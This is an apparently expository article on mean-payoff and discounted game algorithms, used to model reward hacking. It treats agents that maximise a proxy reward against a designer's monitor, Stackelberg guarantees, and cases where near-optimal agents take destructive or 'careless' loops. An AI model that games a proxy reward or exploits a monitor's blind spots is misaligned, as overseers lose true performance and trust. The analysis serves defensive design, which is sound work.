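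The optimal strategies also stop changing once the discount factor λ is close enough to 1. There are finitely many pairs of positional strategies, and the discounted payoff of each pair is a ratio of two polynomials in λ. Two different ratios can be equal at only finitely many values of λ, so the ranking of the payoffs is fixed for all λ above some threshold below 1. Strategies that are optimal at every discount factor above the threshold are called Blackwell-optimal, and they are also optimal for the mean payoff. This gives a second proof that positional strategies suffice.

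In the three-vertex example with the loops f and g, the agent preferred g only when the discount factor λ was above 0.8. If entering g costs C instead of 3, this threshold becomes (C + 1)/(C + 2). With C equal to one million, the agent must look about a million steps ahead before it prefers the hack. A designer who tests at λ = 0.99 will see no hacking in this example for any entry cost above 98. In general, as Loff and Skomra point out, the discount factor may have to be exponentially close to 1 before the discounted game has the same optimal strategies as the mean-payoff game.

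### Value iteration

Zwick and Paterson showed in 1996 how to compute mean-payoff values with Shapley's update. They drop the discounting, start from zero at every vertex, and apply

new x(v) = the best of w(v → u) + x(u).

After k updates, x(v) is the total reward that the guard can secure in a game of exactly k moves from v. Dividing by k gives an estimate of the mean-payoff value. In the running example the numbers are:

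| Moves k | Total from a | Total from b | Average from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 2.2 |

For instance, the third entry for a is the larger of 1 + 5 and 4 + 3. From k = 2 onwards, the total from a is 2k + 1, so the average is 2 + 1/k, which tends to 2.

With two moves left, both players make moves they would never make in the infinite game. The guard first loops at a, then leaves on the last move, for a total of 1 + 4 = 5. The exploiter loops at b, which gives the guard 3 now and nothing afterwards, because returning to a would let the guard collect 4 on the last move. With three or more moves left, both switch to their long-run strategies. A very short evaluation of an exploiter can therefore show the wrong exploit as well as the wrong score.

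The designer needs a bound on the error to know when to stop. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and let c be the value. If the guard plays her optimal positional strategy for k moves, at most n − 1 of those moves lie outside closed cycles, and the closed cycles average at least c, so her total is at least ck − 2(n − 1)W. The exploiter can keep her total to at most ck + 2(n − 1)W. The estimate is therefore within 2(n − 1)W/k of c.

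The value is also the average of a cycle with at most n edges, so it is a fraction with a denominator of at most n. Two different such fractions differ by at least 1/n², so once the error is below half of that, only one is close enough to the estimate to be the value. This takes on the order of n³W updates. In the running example, n is 2 and W is 4, so the value must be a multiple of one half, and the error after k updates is at most 8/k. After 33 updates the estimate is 67/33, or about 2.03, and 2 is the only multiple of one half within 8/33 of it.

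The factor W makes this algorithm pseudopolynomial, and the number of updates needed can in fact grow with W. In the three-vertex example with entry cost C, the k-step totals at s are k for going to f and −C + 2(k − 1) for going to g. Value iteration picks g only when k exceeds C + 2, so an entry cost of one million requires more than a million updates.

### Finding an exploit is easier than finding a guard

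Once the guard has committed to a positional strategy, the worst exploit is the reachable cycle with the lowest average in the graph without her unused edges. Karp published a formula for that average in 1978. Let dₖ(v) be the smallest total reward of any walk with exactly k edges from the start to v, or infinity if no such walk exists. The lowest cycle average is

the minimum over v of the maximum over k < n of (dₙ(v) − dₖ(v)) / (n − k),

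leaving out infinite terms. A table of the dₖ takes about n times m steps for a graph with m edges, whatever the size of the rewards.

Suppose the guard always moves from a to b and play starts at a. After one step, play is at b with total 4. After two steps, it is either at a with total 4 or at b with total 7. The formula gives (4 − 0)/2 = 2 for a and (7 − 4)/1 = 3 for b, so the worst exploit holds her to an average of 2. If she always loops at a, the only reachable cycle has average 1, so moving to b is the better strategy.

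With 100 vertices and two edges at each, the guard would have 2¹⁰⁰ strategies to check. Training her against one good exploiter instead can produce a poor guard. Dorfman and Zwick illustrate the problem with a two-vertex graph. The exploiter owns p and the guard owns q. Both self-loops have reward 0, and the edges p → q and q → p each have reward −1. Both of the exploiter's strategies are optimal, since neither lets the guard average more than 0. If he loops at p, moving from q to p is a best response for her, because a single loss of 1 does not affect the long-run average. If he moves from p to q, she loses 1 at every step with the same response, so looping at q is her only optimal strategy. A monitor trained this way can therefore be a best response to one worst-case attacker and still lose to another who is no stronger.

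Dorfman and Zwick prove that this difficulty is general. Finding an optimal strategy for the guard is as hard as solving the whole game, up to polynomial factors, even given an optimal strategy for the exploiter and the value of every vertex. In one part of the proof, they take a game in which every value is 0, add a vertex t with a self-loop of reward 0, and give the exploiter an edge to t from each of his vertices. Always escaping to t is now optimal for him, which is clear without solving the game. Because he also keeps all his old moves, any strategy that is optimal for the guard in the enlarged game is optimal in the original one.

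The rest of the proof reduces an arbitrary game to games with value 0. Dorfman and Zwick transform the game so that every vertex has the highest value in the original, then average it with a copy whose values have the opposite sign. Solving the combined game identifies some vertices that have this highest value. They remove those vertices and repeat this on the remaining ones, which takes at most n rounds.

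In a discounted game, the guard can find an optimal strategy from the values by choosing, at each vertex v, an edge with w + λ·x(next) equal to x(v). Mean-payoff values can be much less informative. In the running example, both vertices have value 2, so she can't tell from the values alone whether to loop at a or leave.

The missing information is the bias, the lasting advantage of starting at one vertex instead of another. In the table of totals, a stays 2 ahead of b from the second row on, so its bias is 2 higher. If we add to each edge's reward the bias of the vertex it enters and subtract the bias of the vertex it leaves, the rewards become 1 for a → a, 2 for a → b, 2 for b → a and 3 for b → b. Without looking ahead, the guard can then see that leaving a is better, and the exploiter can see that returning to a is better.

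This is a potential-based reward with the bias as the potential, so every mean payoff stays the same. In 1988, Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan based an algorithm for mean-payoff games on such transformations.

### Complexity before 2026

The mean-payoff question lies in both NP and coNP, with positional strategies as the certificates. Jurdziński strengthened this in 1998 by showing that it lies in UP and coUP. UP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has exactly one certificate that the checking algorithm accepts, and coUP is the same for "no". Strategies can't serve as these certificates because a player may have several optimal ones, but the list of values of a discounted game can, if the discount factor λ is close enough to 1. The algorithm applies Shapley's update once and accepts the list only if nothing changes, and by Banach's theorem only one list passes. Chen, Li and Yannakakis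 (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, call this the simplest proof that these games are in UP and coUP.

For years the fastest algorithms were either pseudopolynomial, like value iteration, or randomized and subexponential. Björklund and Vorobyov found a randomized subexponential algorithm for mean-payoff games. Methods of this type set aside one of a player's edges at random, solve the smaller game recursively and check whether the missing edge would improve the strategy. If it would, the player switches to that edge and the method continues from the better strategy. The expected number of steps is about 2^√n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The expectation is over the algorithm's random choices, so the bound holds for every game. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based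 games* (2026) continues the work on the analysis.

Strategy iteration, also called policy iteration, need not use randomness. It starts with any positional strategy for the guard, computes the exploiter's best response and the resulting values, and switches the guard to every edge that is better under those values. In the running example with λ = 0.5, if she starts by looping at a, the values are 2 at a and 1 at b. Moving to b would give 4 + 0.5 · 1 = 4.5, so she switches. The new values are 16/3 at a and 8/3 at b. Looping would now give only 1 + 8/3 = 11/3, so the algorithm stops.

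Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick showed in 2013 that strategy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor λ is constant, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the graph and does not depend on the size of the rewards. The bound grows with 1/(1 − λ), so it is not useful when λ is exponentially close to 1, as the link to the mean payoff may require. In 2011, Friedmann constructed games on which standard strategy iteration takes exponentially many steps. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (2026) concerns two other rules for choosing which edges to switch.

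Progress on deterministic algorithms was slower. In *Deterministic Sub-Exponential Algorithm for Discounted-Sum Games with Unary Weights*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that strategy iteration on a game with n vertices and rewards up to W takes time at most n^(O(W^(1/4)·√n)). This bound is subexponential when the rewards are small constants, but not when they are written in binary.

### Quasipolynomial algorithms

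The first deterministic subexponential algorithm for arbitrary rewards came in 2026 from work on contractions. Chen and colleagues had shown how to split a fixed-point problem with a + b unknowns into an outer problem with b unknowns and an inner one with a unknowns. Each time the outer algorithm needs a function value, the inner algorithm computes it by solving a problem, in a way that keeps the values consistent with one another. Feodorov and Haslebacher applied this split repeatedly to blocks of about √n unknowns. According to Chen and colleagues, the resulting running time for mean-payoff games is the input size to the power O(√n).

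Soleymani and Farina then reached quasipolynomial time. For a contraction with d unknowns that shrinks distances by a factor of 1 − γ, they find a point within ε of the fixed point in at most

(log(1/(γε))) to the power C·log² d

steps, where C is a constant. In a game, d is the number of vertices and γ is 1 − λ. Plain repetition of the update needs a number of steps proportional to 1/γ, whereas here γ enters only through its logarithm. This makes it affordable to choose a discount factor so close to 1 that the discounted game reveals the mean-payoff values.

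Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains the unknown fixed point, with one dimension for each vertex. In each round, it moves one of the two opposite faces in every dimension inwards by an eighth of the cube's width. At least one of the two can always move that far without passing the fixed point. Each round leaves seven eighths of the previous width, so after 104 rounds the width is less than a millionth of the original.

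The hard part is deciding which face can safely move. The algorithm divides the dimensions into a narrow half and a wide half (its internal search boxes needn't be cubes). It solves a smaller fixed-point problem for each half while holding the other dimensions at the centre of the box. It then combines the two answers and applies the contraction once to label faces as near the fixed point or far from it. These labels are reliable only for faces whose distance from the fixed point is almost exactly the smallest or largest.

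Because extending the reliable range in tiny steps would take far too long, Soleymani and Farina adapt AdaBoost, a machine-learning method. AdaBoost combines many weak predictions by voting and concentrates on the cases that earlier votes left in doubt. They shift the faces, collect labels for the shifted boxes and combine the votes. The number of calls is the logarithm of the required improvement, raised to a power of order log d. The dimension halves about log d times before the problem becomes trivial, and multiplying the numbers of calls at these levels gives the exponent log² d.

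Besides games on deterministic graphs, the method solves turn-based games with random transitions in quasipolynomial time, and it approximates the values of Shapley's discounted games with simultaneous moves. Both extensions are relevant to reinforcement learning, where transitions are usually random.

Soleymani and Farina list four OpenAI preprints on the subject, which they describe as concurrent work. Two give algorithms for mean-payoff games on graphs, one deterministic and the other randomised. A third allows random transitions, and the fourth adds a parity condition, which constrains the vertices that a play visits infinitely often. Unlike Soleymani and Farina's approach, all four rely on monotonicity, the fact that raising the values of later positions never lowers the value of an earlier one.

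The mean-payoff preprints belong to a larger release of mathematics produced by an unreleased OpenAI model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 manuscripts in total and says that many of the proofs, though not all, have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI has acknowledged that verification varies and that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. Three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs, have already been removed (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

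No independent review, formal check or improvement of the mean-payoff manuscripts seems to have appeared. Soleymani and Farina separately support a quasipolynomial algorithm with a full proof by a different method. That proof is also recent, and it would be reasonable to wait for specialists to check it before treating the question as settled.

Many older accounts of these games are outdated because they describe quasipolynomial time as unattainable. That view arose from work on parity games, a simpler relative of mean-payoff games for which Calude and colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm in 2017. Attempts to extend their technique to mean-payoff games produced only better pseudopolynomial bounds, and *Set-defined graph classes* (2026) repeats the assessment that this technique alone is unlikely to do more. That assessment may well be right, but the new algorithms use other techniques.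 Even *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) states that all known deterministic algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, a claim made outdated by the work on contractions. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists was still an open question in October 2026.

### Why hard cases seem to be rare

Strategy iteration usually works well in practice despite its exponential worst case. Loff and Skomra compare this to linear programming in the 1970s, when the simplex method was fast on real problems but took exponential time on contrived ones. Spielman and Teng explained that gap in 2004 with smoothed analysis. They let an adversary choose the worst input, added a little random noise to every number, and measured the running time on the result.

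Two papers from 2026 do the same for mean-payoff and discounted games on arbitrary graphs. An adversary picks the graph and rewards between −1 and 1, and independent noise is then added to each reward. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ, Loff and Skomra prove that a form of strategy iteration and new versions of value iteration run in time polynomial in n and 1/ρ with high probability. Their 2024 result covered only ergodic graphs, in which the two players can't trap each other in separate regions.

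Noise helps because the worst cases depend on near-ties. If the average rewards of two loops differ by a billionth, an agent may have to look a billion steps ahead before the difference outweighs a one-time loss of 1 for entering the better loop. After noise of size 0.01, a difference that small is very unlikely, so a much shorter horizon is enough. In general, the discounted game then has the same optimal strategies as the mean-payoff game at a discount factor polynomially close to 1, and strategy iteration is fast at such discount factors. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity* also bounds the expected running time. This is stronger than a high-probability bound, because the noise is drawn only once and rare bad draws could otherwise make the average running time exponential.

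A designer can't assume that a learned reward meets these conditions. A neural reward model's errors are usually correlated across states, but both analyses require independent noise on every edge. The graph may also be too large to write down. All these running times depend on the number of vertices, and in the boat race, 20 targets that can each be standing or knocked over multiply the number of states by about a million. Random transitions are another obstacle. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity* cites a lower bound showing that policy iteration on Markov decision processes can take more than polynomial time even after smoothing.

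## Agents that maximise the proxy: leader-follower games

An agent that maximises the proxy lowers the true reward only when doing so earns it more proxy reward. On a game graph with both rewards on every edge, the designer commits to a strategy and the agent then responds to it. This is a Stackelberg game, with the designer as the leader and the agent as the follower.

Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin (2020), in *The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games*, developed the theory for mean payoffs and discounted sums, and Balachander and colleagues later examined how well its guarantees hold under small errors. Both papers are about program synthesis, where the leader is a program and the follower is its environment. Reading the leader as a designer and the follower as a trained agent is an added interpretation. It fits best when the designer fixes a monitor or filter before training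 starts and doesn't change it afterwards. During training, the agent tries many behaviours against that monitor and keeps the ones that earn proxy reward, so it can arrive at a good response to the designer's strategy without being told what it is.

### Cooperative and adversarial values

Let σ be the designer's strategy and τ the agent's, and write T(σ, τ) and P(σ, τ) for the true and proxy payoffs of the resulting play. A best response to σ is a τ that makes P(σ, τ) as large as possible. There may be several, with very different true payoffs, so Filiot and colleagues distinguish two values:

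cooperative value = sup over σ of [ sup of T(σ, τ) over the best responses τ to σ ],

adversarial value = sup over σ of [ inf of T(σ, τ) over the best responses τ to σ ].

Here sup is the supremum, the smallest number that no choice exceeds, and inf is the infimum, the largest number that no choice falls below. In the cooperative version the designer also picks among the agent's best responses, while in the adversarial version she must plan for the one that is worst for her. Suppose an agent chooses between two loops that both have a proxy reward of 2 but have true rewards of 4 and 0. The cooperative value is then 4 and the adversarial value is 0.

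Most earlier work on graph games had studied the cooperative version. Filiot and colleagues prefer the adversarial version for synthesis because a program should perform well under every rational way of using it. A designer has a similar reason to prefer it, because she can't choose which of two equally rewarded behaviours training will find. That may depend on the network's random starting point and on what the agent tries first.

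Like the zero-sum value, the adversarial value makes more sense as a guarantee than as a prediction, because it can be too pessimistic. If the proxy reward is 0 on every edge, every response is a best response, and an agent that picks the worst of them acts exactly like a hostile opponent. Balachander and colleagues use this observation to prove that deciding whether the adversarial value exceeds a given number is at least as hard as solving a zero-sum mean-payoff game.

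### Paying the agent to behave

Under the mean payoff, the designer may need memory, and she may have no optimal strategy. Filiot and colleagues show both with a three-vertex game. The agent owns v₀ and can move the token from there to v₁ or v₂. At v₂ the token loops forever, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. The designer owns v₁ and can either return the token to v₀ or loop at v₁. The round trip between v₀ and v₁ has an average of 1 for both rewards, while the loop at v₁ has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 2.

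| Designer's rule at v₁ | Proxy payoff if the agent keeps moving to v₁ | True payoff after the worst best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always return | 1 | 0 |
| Always loop | 2 | 0 |
| One loop per return | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| One loop per 10 returns | 22/21 | 20/21 |
| One loop per 100 returns | 202/201 | 200/201 |

If the designer always returns the token, the agent earns 1 whether it cooperates or leaves for v₂, so she has to expect it to leave. If she always loops, the agent stays but her own payoff is 0. Neither positional strategy therefore guarantees her a positive payoff. She does better by looping occasionally, which gives the agent a small bonus for staying. With one loop per k returns, the agent earns 1 + 1/(2k + 1) and the designer gets 2k/(2k + 1).

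She can make the bonus as small as she likes, so the adversarial value is 1. No strategy achieves it. A true payoff of exactly 1 requires loops so rare that their long-run share is zero, which makes the agent indifferent again. The cooperative value is also 1, and she achieves it by always returning the token. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, there is always a positional strategy that achieves the value.

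Similarly, the agent may have no best response. In another example from the same paper, the agent can loop at its own vertex any number of times, earning nothing, before it passes the token to the designer. Her strategy depends on the number of loops. After k loops, she repeats a cycle of k steps that give the agent 2 and one step that gives it 1, for an average of (2k + 1)/(k + 1). Each extra loop raises this average, but an agent that loops forever gets 0.

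The agent can lack a best response only if the leader's strategy uses infinite memory. Against a finite-memory strategy, the agent faces a finite graph, and reaching and repeating the cycle with the highest average proxy payoff is a best response. To cover every strategy, Filiot and colleagues define the mean-payoff values with ε-best responses, whose proxy payoff is within ε of the supremum, and let ε shrink to zero. These responses exist for every positive ε.

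### Following a play and punishing departures

To guarantee a true payoff above some number c, the designer can offer the agent a play to follow and threaten to punish it for leaving. For a play with a true payoff above c and a proxy payoff of d, a vertex is bad if the agent, starting there, can force both a true payoff of at most c and a proxy payoff of at least d. The play is a witness if it avoids all bad vertices. Filiot and colleagues prove that the adversarial value exceeds c exactly when a witness exists.

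The designer follows the witness for as long as the agent does. If the agent departs from it, she switches to a strategy that guarantees a true payoff above c or a proxy payoff below d. She has such a strategy because the vertex isn't bad and these games are determined, meaning that if one player can't force an outcome, the other can prevent it. The agent can get d by following the witness, so any response that earns it less than d is not a best response. Every best response therefore gives the designer more than c, whether or not it follows the witness.

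In the three-vertex game, the play with one loop per 10 returns is a witness for c = 0.9. Its true payoff is about 0.95 and its proxy payoff about 1.05. The agent can deviate only by moving to v₂, where it gets 1, so the designer doesn't need to punish the deviation.

In other games, the punishment may also hurt the designer, since it can push the proxy payoff below d by letting the true payoff fall far below c. The threat does not lower her payoff if the agent responds perfectly, but if the agent deviates by mistake, she carries out a punishment that harms both of them.

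An algorithm can't easily check an infinite play, so Filiot and colleagues look for a shorter certificate. Each simple cycle (one that repeats no vertex) can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its average true reward and average proxy reward. A play that divides its time among several cycles has payoffs between their points. If a mixture of three cycles gives both sides enough, the triangle formed by their points overlaps the region of acceptable payoffs. One of the triangle's edges must then overlap that region too, so two cycles are enough.

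The certificate consists of these two cycles, the share of time on each, the paths that connect them and a positional punishing strategy for every vertex along the way. It can be checked in polynomial time, so the question is in NP. The zero-sum version also has short certificates for "no", but neither paper gives any for the adversarial value. Balachander and colleagues add that whenever the adversarial value exceeds c, the designer has a finite-memory strategy, with a pseudopolynomial number of memory states, that guarantees more than c.

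The designer's problem is still hard when she is restricted to positional strategies. Balachander and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete by a reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. In their game, the token makes laps through the designer's vertices, and at each vertex she turns one number into either true reward or proxy reward. Before the first lap, the agent can leave for a loop that gives no true reward and a proxy reward per lap equal to half the sum of all the numbers, minus half a unit.

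Suppose the numbers are 1 and 3, so that leaving is worth 1.5 per lap to the agent. A positional strategy splits the numbers the same way on every lap, so to keep the agent, the designer has to give it at least the 3, which leaves her at most 1. If she can remember which lap she is on, she can alternate who gets the 3 and who gets the 1, and each then averages 2 per lap.

### Discounted rewards

With discounted sums, the agent always has a best response. If a play falls short of the supremum, then after finitely many steps it is certain to fall short by at least some positive amount, because later rewards are too heavily discounted to close the gap. Filiot and colleagues suppose that every play falls short and cut each one off at that point. This leaves a finite tree, so one branch has the smallest such amount. Every play would then miss the supremum by at least that amount, which contradicts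 the definition of a supremum.

Computing the values is harder for the discounted sum than for the mean payoff. Filiot and colleagues show that a method for deciding whether the cooperative value reaches a given threshold would also solve the target discounted-sum problem. That problem is to decide, given a rational discount factor λ and rational numbers a, b and t, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. In 2020 it was unknown whether any algorithm could solve every case, and *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* still uses the problem to gauge the difficulty of related questions about discounted games.

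When a = 0, b = 1 and λ = 1/3, a sequence that starts with 0 has a discounted sum of at most 1/2, and one that starts with 1 has a sum of at least 1, so no sequence sums to 3/4. If a target is not ruled out in this way, it determines the first term, and one can subtract that term, divide by λ and ask the same question about the new target. Dividing by 1/3 never produces larger denominators, so the targets eventually repeat or leave the possible range, and either result settles the question. If λ is 2/5 instead, each division multiplies the target by 5/2, so the denominators can keep growing and the procedure may never end.

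In the corresponding game, the agent chooses between two branches. In the first, the designer picks a or b at every step, and her true reward equals the proxy reward the agent loses. In the second, the agent loses as much as it would if her picks summed to t, and she gets 1 less than that amount. If her picks sum to less than t, the agent takes the first branch and she falls short of the target. If they sum to more, it takes the second, and she falls short again. She gets the full amount only if her picks sum to exactly t and the agent breaks the tie in her favour. For a = 0, b = 1, λ = 2/3 and t = 3/2, she needs infinite memory to reach that sum. An adversarial agent would break the tie against her, so this construction doesn't cover the adversarial value, but Filiot and colleagues left the threshold question for that value open as well.

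They do give an algorithm for an approximate version, the gap problem. Given a tolerance ε, the algorithm must answer "yes" if the value is above c + ε and "no" if it is below c − ε, and may give either answer in between. Let W be the largest absolute reward, and choose N so that λᴺW/(1 − λ) is less than ε/2. Rewards after step N then change the designer's payoff by less than ε/2. She can follow her original strategy for N steps and then switch to a positional one. If the agent's moves so far are consistent with a best response, she helps it maximise its proxy payoff from then on; otherwise, she minimises that payoff. The agent therefore still has no reason to depart from its best responses.

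The algorithm only has to search strategies of this form, and there are finitely many. But for λ = 0.9, W = 3 and ε = 0.1, N is 61, and with two choices at each step the tree has more than 10¹⁸ branches. A much faster method is unlikely, because Filiot and colleagues prove that the gap problem is NP-hard for both values. Their proof also uses the partition problem, but the token passes each number only once, so the designer can't avoid the difficulty by alternating between splits.

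### How a small error can ruin a guarantee

So far we have assumed that the designer knows the proxy reward exactly and that the agent maximises it perfectly. In practice, her graph may simplify a learned reward model, and training usually stops before reaching an optimum. In a zero-sum game, a small error in the weights lowers a guarantee only slightly. Balachander and colleagues show that the same is not true for a leader whose follower has its own payoff.

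In their main example, the designer chooses L or R, and the agent then makes a second choice. After L, the agent prefers LL, where the true payoff is 10, to LR, where it is 0. After R, it prefers RL, where the true payoff is 8. If the weights are right, the designer should choose L. Suppose the proxy payoff is 10 for LL and 9 for LR, but any weight may be wrong by up to 0.6. The actual proxy payoffs might then be 9.45 for LL and 9.55 for LR. In that case the agent would choose LR, and the designer would get 0 instead of 10.

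This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent loses at most 2δ of true payoff if the proxy is within δ of the true reward on every edge. At LR the proxy is about 9 higher than the true reward, so the bound is at least 18, which is too loose to be useful here. The error of 0.6 is in the designer's belief about the proxy, and it is enough to change which of two very different outcomes the agent prefers.

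Small errors can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Balachander and colleagues prove this with an agent that chooses between two exits, one with a true payoff of 0 and the other with a true payoff of −2μ, where μ can be any positive number. The proxy slightly favours the first exit. A small error in the weights can remove this difference, and the designer then has to expect −2μ. Even if the weights are exact, an agent that settles for slightly less than its best proxy payoff may take the second exit.

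### Guarding against near-best responses

Balachander and colleagues propose that the designer judge each strategy by its worst result against all ε-best responses. Their ε-adversarial value is

sup over σ of [ inf of T(σ, τ) over all τ whose proxy payoff is less than ε below the supremum ].

Suppose that each weight in the designer's model, true or proxy, is off by less than δ. They prove that if a strategy guarantees her c against all 2δ-best responses in the model, it gives her more than c − δ against a real agent that responds optimally. The factor of 2 is needed because the model can understate the proxy value of the agent's actual response by up to δ and overstate that of another response by as much. The δ subtracted from c covers the error in the true reward. If the real agent may also fall short of its optimum by up to ε, she has to guard against all responses within 2δ + ε of the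 best one in the model.

With δ = 0.6, the designer in the example has to guard against 1.2-best responses. LR is only 1 below LL, which is within that margin, so L now guarantees her nothing. R still guarantees 8 in the model, and so more than 7.4 in reality. By choosing R, she gives up 2 if her model is right and avoids a loss of 10 if it is slightly wrong.

As ε grows, the modelled agent changes from a perfect proxy maximiser to a hostile opponent, because eventually every response counts as good enough. In the example where the agent can go to f, g or the harmful vertex h, with mean proxy payoffs of 1, 2 and −5, the designer can guarantee a true payoff of 0 for every ε up to 7, but only −10 above that. Her choice of ε therefore reflects how well she thinks the agent optimises. Balachander and colleagues can also compute the largest ε for which she can still guarantee a true payoff above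 a given c.

In the game with v₀, v₁ and v₂, the ε-adversarial value is 1 − ε for every ε below 1. To keep the agent from v₂, the designer has to give it a bonus of ε, which reduces her true payoff by the same amount. For ε = 0.2, one loop per two returns gives her 0.8 and the agent 1.2. Here she attains the value exactly, because the agent would lose the full 0.2 by leaving for v₂, and the definition covers only shortfalls smaller than ε.

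The designer always has a strategy that achieves the ε-adversarial value, but Balachander and colleagues show that it may need infinite memory. In their example, the agent's loop rewards only the designer, her loop rewards only the agent, and moving between the loops rewards neither. To reach the value, the players must stay at each loop for longer and longer so that these moves become a vanishing share of the play, which requires the designer to count higher and higher. With finite memory, she can still get as close to the value as she likes.

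The protection adds little to the known computational complexity. Deciding whether the ε-adversarial value exceeds c is still in NP, and the designer again needs a pseudopolynomial number of memory states. Computing the value takes at most exponential time. The algorithm tracks which vertices a play has visited, because the threat of punishment must work at each one. This tracking can multiply the size of the graph by 2ⁿ.

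Researchers have used the same remedy in other leader-follower models. *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games* (2022) applies it to very large populations of followers, and *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) also considers the leader's worst case over approximately optimal responses. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), the follower has a finite list of actions. Its algorithm identifies the actions that would give the leader too little, and looks for a leader strategy under which some acceptable action earns the follower at least δ more than any of those actions. In training, this would mean adjusting a monitor until good behaviour earns more proxy reward than hacking, by a margin that allows for error.

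A designer who has to estimate the payoffs from noisy samples needs such a margin too. According to *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021), she can come within ε of the optimum if the follower's best action always beats its second-best by more than ε. Without that margin, the guarantee includes an extra error term that reflects how much the follower's ε-best responses can reduce her payoff.

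### Several proxies or several agents

An agent may train on several proxies at once, and the designer may not know how it will trade one off against another. *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Extended Version)* (2022) studies a follower with several yes-or-no objectives. The leader must succeed against every Pareto-optimal response, meaning any response where the follower couldn't achieve another objective without giving one up. Brihaye, Bruyère and Reghem (2023), in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis with Quantitative Reachability Objectives*, extend this to weighted graphs on which the leader wants to reach a target within a limit on total edge weight. They prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

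In one version of the game with several agents, the designer commits to a strategy and the agents settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them gains by changing its strategy alone. For mean payoffs and an arbitrary number of agents, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* lists as an open problem whether any algorithm can decide if the designer can guarantee a given payoff.

### When the designer has no moves

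The calculation is much simpler if the designer owns no vertices or has already fixed a finite-memory strategy, because only the agent then has choices left. We can find the worst true payoff among the agent's near-optimal responses in polynomial time by solving a linear programme, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The constraints that describe the agent's options are the same kind that Balachander and colleagues use to check punishing strategies.

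For each edge e, let x(e) be the long-run share of steps on which the token crosses e. These shares are non-negative and add up to 1. At every vertex, the shares of the incoming edges have the same total as those of the outgoing edges, because the token leaves as often as it arrives. Let T(e) and P(e) be the true and proxy rewards, and let P* be the highest average proxy reward of any reachable cycle. The programme is to

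minimise Σ x(e)·T(e), subject to Σ x(e)·P(e) ≥ P* − ε

and the constraints on the shares.

The solution is a lower bound on the true payoff of any response with a proxy payoff of at least P* − ε, because the shares along any such play come arbitrarily close to satisfying the constraints. The agent can attain this bound if the cycles it uses lie in one strongly connected component, a part of the graph in which every vertex can reach every other. It repeats one cycle many times and then moves to the next, staying longer each time, so the share of the play spent moving between cycles tends to zero. The designer therefore solves one programme for each reachable component, with the same P*, and takes the lowest result.

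For example, suppose the agent can make three round trips of equal length from the same vertex:

| Round trip | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 10 |
| Careless | 4 | 9 |
| Destructive | 0 | 5 |

A perfect proxy maximiser always makes the honest trip, and the true payoff is 10. If the agent may fall short of the best proxy payoff by ε = 0.5, then in the worst case it makes honest trips half the time and careless trips the other half, for a true payoff of 7. An agent with 95 per cent of the best proxy score might therefore deliver only 70 per cent of the true payoff that a perfect proxy maximiser would. The worst-case true payoff falls to 4 at ε = 1, 2 at ε = 3 and 0 at ε = 5.

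The designer loses 6 units of true payoff for the first unit of proxy payoff the agent gives up, and only 1 for each later unit. Within a single component, the loss per unit never increases as ε grows, because the worst-case agent starts with the deviations that destroy the most true payoff per unit of proxy payoff. It also needs at most two cycles, as a witness does.

If the agent can't move back and forth between two cycles, it can't mix them, and the worst case drops suddenly once ε reaches the difference between their proxy payoffs. The fall from 10 to 0 after L is an example. A designer who solves the programme for several values of ε can see whether a slightly worse optimiser would lower her worst-case payoff slightly or to zero.

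Balachander and colleagues use a game with two connected loops to show that a designer's payoff can be robust to errors in the weights but not to an imprecise agent. Suppose the first loop has a true reward of 100 and a proxy reward of 2, and the second has 0 for both. If each weight is off by less than 1, the agent's only best response is still the first loop, and the true payoff is above 99. If the weights are exact but the agent may fall short of its best proxy payoff by 0.5, it can spend a quarter of its time in the second loop, which lowers the true payoff to 75. A simulation that varies the weights but assumes a perfect optimiser would miss this loss.

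With discounting, x(e) becomes a discounted frequency, and the outgoing total at each vertex equals λ times the incoming total, plus 1 at the starting vertex. The programme is exact if the agent can randomise, because some randomised policy produces every set of frequencies that meets these constraints. There may be no single play that matches a given mixture exactly, which is the same difficulty as in the target discounted-sum problem.

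In both versions, the programme needs the true reward T(e) of every edge, but a real designer can at best say which true rewards she considers possible.

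## A true reward that is fixed but unknown

Suppose the designer has narrowed the true reward down to a set of candidates, one of which holds throughout the play. If each edge's reward could vary independently, she could lower every weight to its minimum and solve an ordinary problem. But the candidates usually link the edges. For example, the boat's designer may not know whether its owner cares more about speed or about an undamaged hull, and either answer sets the reward of every edge. If she lowered each edge to its minimum, she would be scoring each stretch of the race by whichever standard is harsher there, and the resulting reward would match neither candidate.

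### A finite list of candidates

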